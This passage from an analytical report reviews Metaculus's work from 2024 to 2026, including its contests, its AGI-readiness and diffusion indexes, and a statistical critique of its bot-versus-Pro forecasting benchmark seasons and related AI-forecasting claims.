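| Bridgewater contest | $25,000 | Over 17,000 registrations; job offers after the first contest |
| Astral Codex Ten contest | $10,000 | Over 3,000 forecasters |
| Forecast With GiveWell | $5,500 | Comments to improve a charity evaluator's expectations of its grants |
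| Bright Line Watch | $2,500 | Questions on US democracy, also put to 500 academics |
| Portuguese-language tournament | $1,500 | Part of an effort that brought in thousands of Brazilians |
| Respiratory Outlook 2024/25 | Not stated | Forecasts for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |

AI had the largest prize pool in the post, but the clearest public use of forecasts was in health. The CDC included combined probability estimates in its annual respiratory disease outlook for the first time, and eight Pro Forecasters were sending the agency regular forecasts and analysis. This is better evidence that Metaculus informed a public body than anything in Dempsey's letter, although christian didn't name a decision the CDC made differently as a result.

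AI also made up a larger share of the smaller projects than in 2022. Four of the 11 collaborations, workshops and security projects that christian listed were about AI. In Dempsey's letter, AI appeared in three of 19 bullets, but the comparison is rough because her bullets also covered software and funding. One of the four projects christian listed was Threshold 2030, a workshop where 30 experts assessed AI's likely economic impact. Another was Five Years After AGI, a series with questions about employment, the distribution of wealth and the risk of human extinction once AGI exists.

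Even this count misses some of the AI-related activity. The entry on the Astral Codex Ten contest doesn't mention bots, though Alexander wrote in *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* that bots were the part he was most excited about that year.

### How a forecasting index works

*The State of Metaculus* also introduced the company's first forecasting index, on how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030. "Readiness" is far too vague to pass the clairvoyant test. Metaculus's question writers already knew to break such a question into narrower ones, and an index combines the forecasts on those questions into a single number.

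The author of an index gives each question a weight for how informative it is, and a direction, which determines whether a higher probability raises or lowers the total. The index is the weighted average, as Metaculus explained when it launched the feature. Here is an invented index with three questions, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Question, for 2030 | Forecast | Direction | Weight | Value used |
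|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the law require safety tests for the most capable AI systems? | 60% | Raises | 3 | 60 |
| Will an outsider have stolen a leading AI model? | 40% | Lowers | 2 | 60 |
| Will most large cities have a plan for AI-related job losses? | 30% | Raises | 1 | 30 |

Theft would be bad news, so the second row uses the 60% chance that it doesn't happen. The index is (3 × 60 + 2 × 60 + 1 × 30) ÷ 6, or 55. If forecasters raise the chance of theft to 70%, that row's value drops to 30 and the index falls to 45.

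According to Metaculus's *AGI Readiness Index*, the index's eight questions came from a workshop in November 2024 at The Curve, an AI conference. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and chose three things to ask an oracle about the world just before its arrival. The group then narrowed down the list.

Each of the eight questions will resolve based on what happens, but no outcome can show whether the weights are right. Two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about readiness if one thinks safety laws matter most and the other cares more about security. Metaculus publishes the weights and invites users to dispute them, which makes the disagreement visible but doesn't settle it. A change in the index over time is therefore easier to interpret than its level.

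### What Metaculus built in 2025

In June 2025 Metaculus opened a series of questions on *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote and to which FutureSearch had contributed. *AI 2027* predicts that AI agents will begin to automate AI research in 2027 and that a race between the United States and China will follow. Metaculus turned milestones from the scenario into questions, with input from the authors, so that users could judge each step separately.

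The AI Diffusion Index followed in July. It tracks how quickly society will adopt AI through 2030, a question closely related to the gap Prieto had noticed between AI's test results and its effects elsewhere. By mid-2026 Metaculus had three indexes, with 21 questions on AI diffusion, eight on readiness for AGI and 40 on threats to US democracy.

Metaculus also looked for more paying clients. In September 2025 it advertised for a head of consulting services, who would close deals, build a team and develop "a sustainable revenue stream". It reported growing demand from governments, charities, think tanks and companies, and gave AI governance, geopolitical risk and public health as examples. By then, its last known platform grant was more than a year old. In 2026, it was offering organizations private copies of its platform and the services of its Pros.

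Much of the 2024 plan had reached users by then, at least in a simple form:

| Idea in the plan | What followed |
|---|---|
| Indexes | Three by mid-2026 |
| Withdrawing from a question | Available by February 2025 |
| Easier entry of continuous forecasts | Keyboard entry from March 2025 |
| Structured arguments | "Key Factors" displayed on questions |
| Linked conditions | Question Links, an experimental feature, from August 2025 |
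| A simpler view for readers | Still under consideration in February 2025 |

The Key Factors feature shows how far Metaculus had got with explaining forecasts. On the question *What percentage of workers will report that they use AI daily*, 12 forecasters gave a combined estimate of 71.4% for 2029. Two short factors beside it were each labeled as pushing the estimate up. One was "Awareness of AI integration is limited", and it's hard to see from those words alone why limited awareness would mean more daily use.

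Metaculus's news from February to October 2025 includes no launch of the more ambitious ideas: unscored causal questions, quantitative models built from forecasters' comments, and the language-model assistants in Chevalier's plan. The company may have added some of the assistants without announcing them. Its posts in those months about building with language models were about bots that forecast on their own.

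## The AI benchmark reports, July 2024 to December 2026

Metaculus announced the AI Forecasting Benchmark in June 2024 as a series of four quarterly tournaments for bots, each with $30,000 in prizes. The first opened in July. Anyone could read the questions, but only bots could answer them. OpenAI and Anthropic donated credits to help builders pay for their models. At the launch, Metaculus wrote that AI was catching up with human forecasters but that the rate of progress was unclear.

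Many earlier studies had tested AI forecasters on old questions, which is quick, but a model may have seen the answers in its training data or may find them in a search. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* gives this risk as the reason for using live questions instead.

### How a season works

In the spring 2026 season, which ran from 7 January to 15 April, Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it 90 minutes later. The season had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, on subjects from Tesla's deliveries to global temperatures. Metaculus ran more than 60 of the bots itself, and these can't win prizes. They share one short prompt but run on different AI models, so Metaculus can compare the models.

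Ten Pros answered a random sample of about a third of the questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. Metaculus hid their forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days. Only the forecasts standing when a question closed counted, so both sides could use the latest news.

Metaculus then compares a team of all ten Pros with a team of the ten bots that had the highest total scores on the questions the Pros didn't answer. Choosing the bots that did best on the shared questions would have favored bots that were lucky on those questions. On binary questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. On numeric questions, Metaculus averages the members' probability distributions.

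### The head-to-head score

The bot team's score on a binary question is 100 × ln(bot probability / Pro probability), using the probabilities the teams gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bots say 60% and the Pros say 70%:

- If the answer is Yes, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.70), or −15.4.
- If the answer is No, the bots had given that outcome 40% and the Pros 30%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.40 / 0.30), or +28.8.

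On average, the bots will lose about 2 points if the true chance of Yes is 70% and gain about 2 if it is 60%. The result of any one question therefore affects the score far more than the difference in skill does, and luck can still greatly affect the score over a season of 100 questions.

Some questions move the bots' average score much further. Metaculus gives the example of whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, to which the Pros gave a 78% chance and the bots 20%. He didn't attend. By the same formula, the bots gained 129 points on that question, which raises their average over 100 questions by 1.3.

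An average score of −20 means that the bots typically assigned the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 41% instead of 50%. An average of −1.25 means about 1% less.

### Six comparisons and their titles

The table lists each report's title and result. The 95% interval is the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the teams were equally good.

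| Season | Title of the report | Bot team's score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | Can AI Outpredict Humans? | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | Bots Are Closing the Gap | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | Human Pros Crush Bots | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | Pros Maintain Clear Lead | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00002 |
| Spring 2026 | Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 0.49 |
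| Summer 2026 | Pros Beat Bots, Gap Remains Small | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.935 |

(Metaculus published one-sided p-values for Q2 2025 and spring 2026, which are doubled here to match the others. The summer interval is an estimate worked back from the p-value.)

The Pros scored higher every time, but the whole interval is below zero only in Q3 2024 and the first two quarters of 2025. The titles reflect the latest score more than its uncertainty. "Bots Are Closing the Gap" described a 2.4-point improvement between two seasons whose intervals were each about 20 points wide. When EA Forum readers questioned this, the post's author at Metaculus agreed the title was "a bit dramatic". The gap doubled the next season.

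"Human Pros Crush Bots" had much better support, although Wilson and Bash, who wrote that report, warned that they couldn't tell whether bots were gaining or losing ground. "Pros Beat Bots" is a weak description of summer 2026. The Pros led by 0.26 points per question over about 100 questions, or about 26 points in total, which is less than the bots would gain from a single No in the 60% and 70% example. Wilson wrote that the sample wasn't enough to confirm that the Pros were really ahead. The summer gap is closer to zero than the spring one, but it's measured less precisely, so it's weaker evidence that the two groups were nearly equal.

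### Are the seasons comparable?

In Q1 2025, Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions to the contest, which had used only binary questions in its two 2024 seasons. It also changed how it picked the bot team. For *Can AI Outpredict Humans*, staff tried teams of two to ten bots on the bot-only questions and kept the size that scored best, which was nine. In Q4 2024 the "team" was a single bot, and since Q1 2025 it has been the top ten bots.

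Splitting the scores by type of question removes part of the problem:

| Season | Binary | Multiple choice | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | – | – |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | – | – |
| Q1 2025 | −9.8 | −37.5 | −8.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −14.8 | −32.9 | −23.2 |
| Spring 2026 | −2.5 | −5.0 | +3.5 |

On binary questions, the bots did about as well in Q1 2025 as in 2024, so most of their apparent decline that season came from poor scores on multiple-choice questions. But the new question types can't explain the improvement in 2026. With spring 2026's mix of questions, the bots would still have scored about −18.7 in Q2 2025. The samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions in spring 2026, but the bots' scores improved on all three question types.

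The numeric result is less certain. Some questions can only have a whole number as an answer, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver. Bots submit forecasts as data and can put all their probability on whole numbers, while a person using the website can't. This raises a bot's score without making it a better forecaster. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it found them.

The competitors changed too. The field grew from 55 bots in Q3 2024 to 274 in summer 2026, so the ten best now come from a much larger pool. The Pros may also have improved. Those Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team had helped them more than AI tools had. Improvement among the Pros could explain why the gap didn't shrink in the first year, even though the bots seemed to be getting better. One sign of the bots' progress is that an in-house bot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, with only small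 changes to its prompt, fell from 4th of 55 in Q3 2024 to 82nd of 96 in Q2 2025.

Fall 2025 is missing from the tables because Metaculus doesn't seem to have compared bots with Pros that season. It did run the bot tournament, and 39 developers answered its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* afterwards. But the spring 2026 report gives Q2 2025 as the previous comparison with Pros, and Metaculus lists no report comparing the two for the fall.

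Metaculus doesn't seem to have explained the omission. *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, from December 2025, describes seasons that take most of their questions from the main site so that bots can be compared with the Community Prediction. Metaculus may have relied on that comparison in the fall instead of the Pros. There is no separate Q3 2025 season because the main tournament had moved from four seasons a year to three.

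### FutureEval

In February 2026 Metaculus renamed the benchmark FutureEval. According to Metaculus, it has three parts:

- The model leaderboard ranks major AI models, all using a simple fixed prompt, on most open Metaculus questions.
- The bot tournaments offer about $175,000 a year, with $50,000 for each four-month season and $1,000 for MiniBench, a smaller contest that runs every two weeks.
- The human baselines are the Community Prediction and the Pros' forecasts on around 100 questions per tournament.

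The leaderboard tests what a model can do with a news search and a prompt of about 30 lines, while tournament entrants can add as much scaffolding (software that does research, runs several models and combines their answers) as they like. The winner in Q2 2025, a hobbyist's bot called Panshul42, wrote one report on how often similar events had happened and another on the details of the case. It then combined five forecasts from three models.

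At first, scaffolding seemed to add little. An in-house bot running OpenAI's o1 won the Q1 2025 tournament, and one running o3 came second in the next. One builder quit after nine months, concluding that a one-line prompt to the best model beat everything they had made. By spring 2026 the best in-house bot ranked 18th, the first time in the series that none had made the top ten.

In May 2026, Metaculus (2026) synthesized 11 analyses: the first four comparisons with Pros, six other studies and the leaderboard. It estimated that good scaffolding raised bots' scores about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The estimate is based on fall 2025, when the five best bots with scaffolding beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question and leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month.

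The synthesis also recommends using a leading model, drawing on several sources of research, combining forecasts and avoiding extreme probabilities. The advice on models has the best support, because Metaculus tested many models with the same prompt. Much of the rest relies on surveys of bot makers, which can't show whether a technique helps or is just common among people who build good bots. In the larger spring 2026 survey, with 58 responses, no technique had a statistically significant link to performance after Metaculus corrected for running 33 tests.

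### "By a large margin"

The synthesis also states that the Pros had led in each quarter "by a large margin". In a mid-2026 newsletter, Metaculus repeated that they had led "every season by a large margin".

This is a fair description of both 2025 seasons, but it's too strong for Q4 2024. The Pros led by an estimated 8.9 points that quarter, but the interval runs from an 18.8-point Pro lead to a 1-point bot lead. The synthesis includes this interval and its p-value of 0.079, so a careful reader could spot the problem. Metaculus had thus used the same result to support both the claim that bots were closing the gap and the claim that Pros were far ahead.

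The claim was also old when the newsletter came out, since all four seasons behind it had ended by mid-2025. The spring 2026 tournament had stopped taking forecasts in April, but Metaculus didn't publish its much closer result until September. Meanwhile the claim had spread to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, which quotes "by a large margin" as evidence that AI has not caught up. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, so it has a commercial interest in whether AI catches up. It also pointed out that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them.

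### Has AI caught up with top forecasters?

In its May synthesis, Metaculus rejected earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, mainly because those claims relied on old questions. One paper reported that a language model had narrowly beaten the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions. The model did so only after a statistical correction that the researchers hadn't applied to the crowd, and the result didn't replicate on a different set of questions.

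That objection doesn't apply to the claim the Forecasting Research Institute made in July, because its benchmark, ForecastBench, uses questions whose answers are unknown when the AI systems forecast. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from a company called Cassi AI, was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

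But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It uses a statistical extrapolation to estimate how they would do on newer questions, and it says this method becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new predictions in fall 2026. On the market questions, *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. If it is that hard to do better than copying the price, matching the superforecasters on these questions is less impressive.

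The other main evidence comes from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions in which bots can compete with people but can't win prizes. In the spring 2026 Cup, humans took the top two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. Scott Alexander called this a statistical dead heat in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

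Simple bots do less well in the Cup than their overall ranks suggest. In fall 2025, Metaculus's in-house bot ranked 23rd of 539 entrants, in the top 5%, but many of the people it beat had answered only a few questions. Among the 42 entrants who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, it also ranked 23rd, slightly below the middle.

On 19 November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Cup. Less than two weeks later, Wilson published the summer results under a title that described the Pros as the winners. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a gap of −0.26 with a p-value of 0.935 would be fairly common if the teams were equal, though it doesn't prove that they are. The result doesn't support "beat", since the bot team has yet to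 finish ahead of the Pros in a published comparison.

### Why the tests give different answers

| Test | AI side | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team comparison, summer 2026 | Ten best bots, combined | Ten Pros, combined | Pros ahead by 0.26, easily due to chance |
| Individual leaderboard, summer 2026 | Each bot alone | Each Pro alone | Pros take the top four places and six of the top ten |
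| FutureEval model leaderboard, May 2026 | One model with a fixed prompt | Pros' average over time | Best model about 16 points behind |
| Metaculus Cup, 20 August 2026 | Each bot alone | Anyone who enters | A bot first, with five bots in the top ten |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Each system alone | Superforecasters' median, last collected in 2024 | Several systems indistinguishable from it |

Combining bots' forecasts improves their score. In spring 2026 the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Different bots make different mistakes, and taking the median cancels some of them. The Pros can already read each other's reasoning, so combining their forecasts may add less. That would explain why the bot teams scored almost as well as the Pro team that season even though nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. Adding more bots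 eventually stops helping because the added bots are weaker. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

Metaculus ranks individuals by total score, so missing questions hurts a forecaster's rank. In spring 2026 a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-best average among all Pros and bots, but it finished 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 shared questions. Its average was very uncertain, and it could have been lucky with the questions it answered. The Cup also adds up scores, but it averages each question's score over the whole time the question is open, which rewards forecasters who keep updating. In the bot tournament, each bot has 90 minutes to forecast, and only its last forecast counts.

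The ranking of cassi, a bot presumably from the company that leads ForecastBench, depended heavily on the test. On 20 August it was fourth in the summer Cup, behind one other bot and two people. On the questions that both it and the Pros answered in spring 2026, it finished behind all ten Pros.
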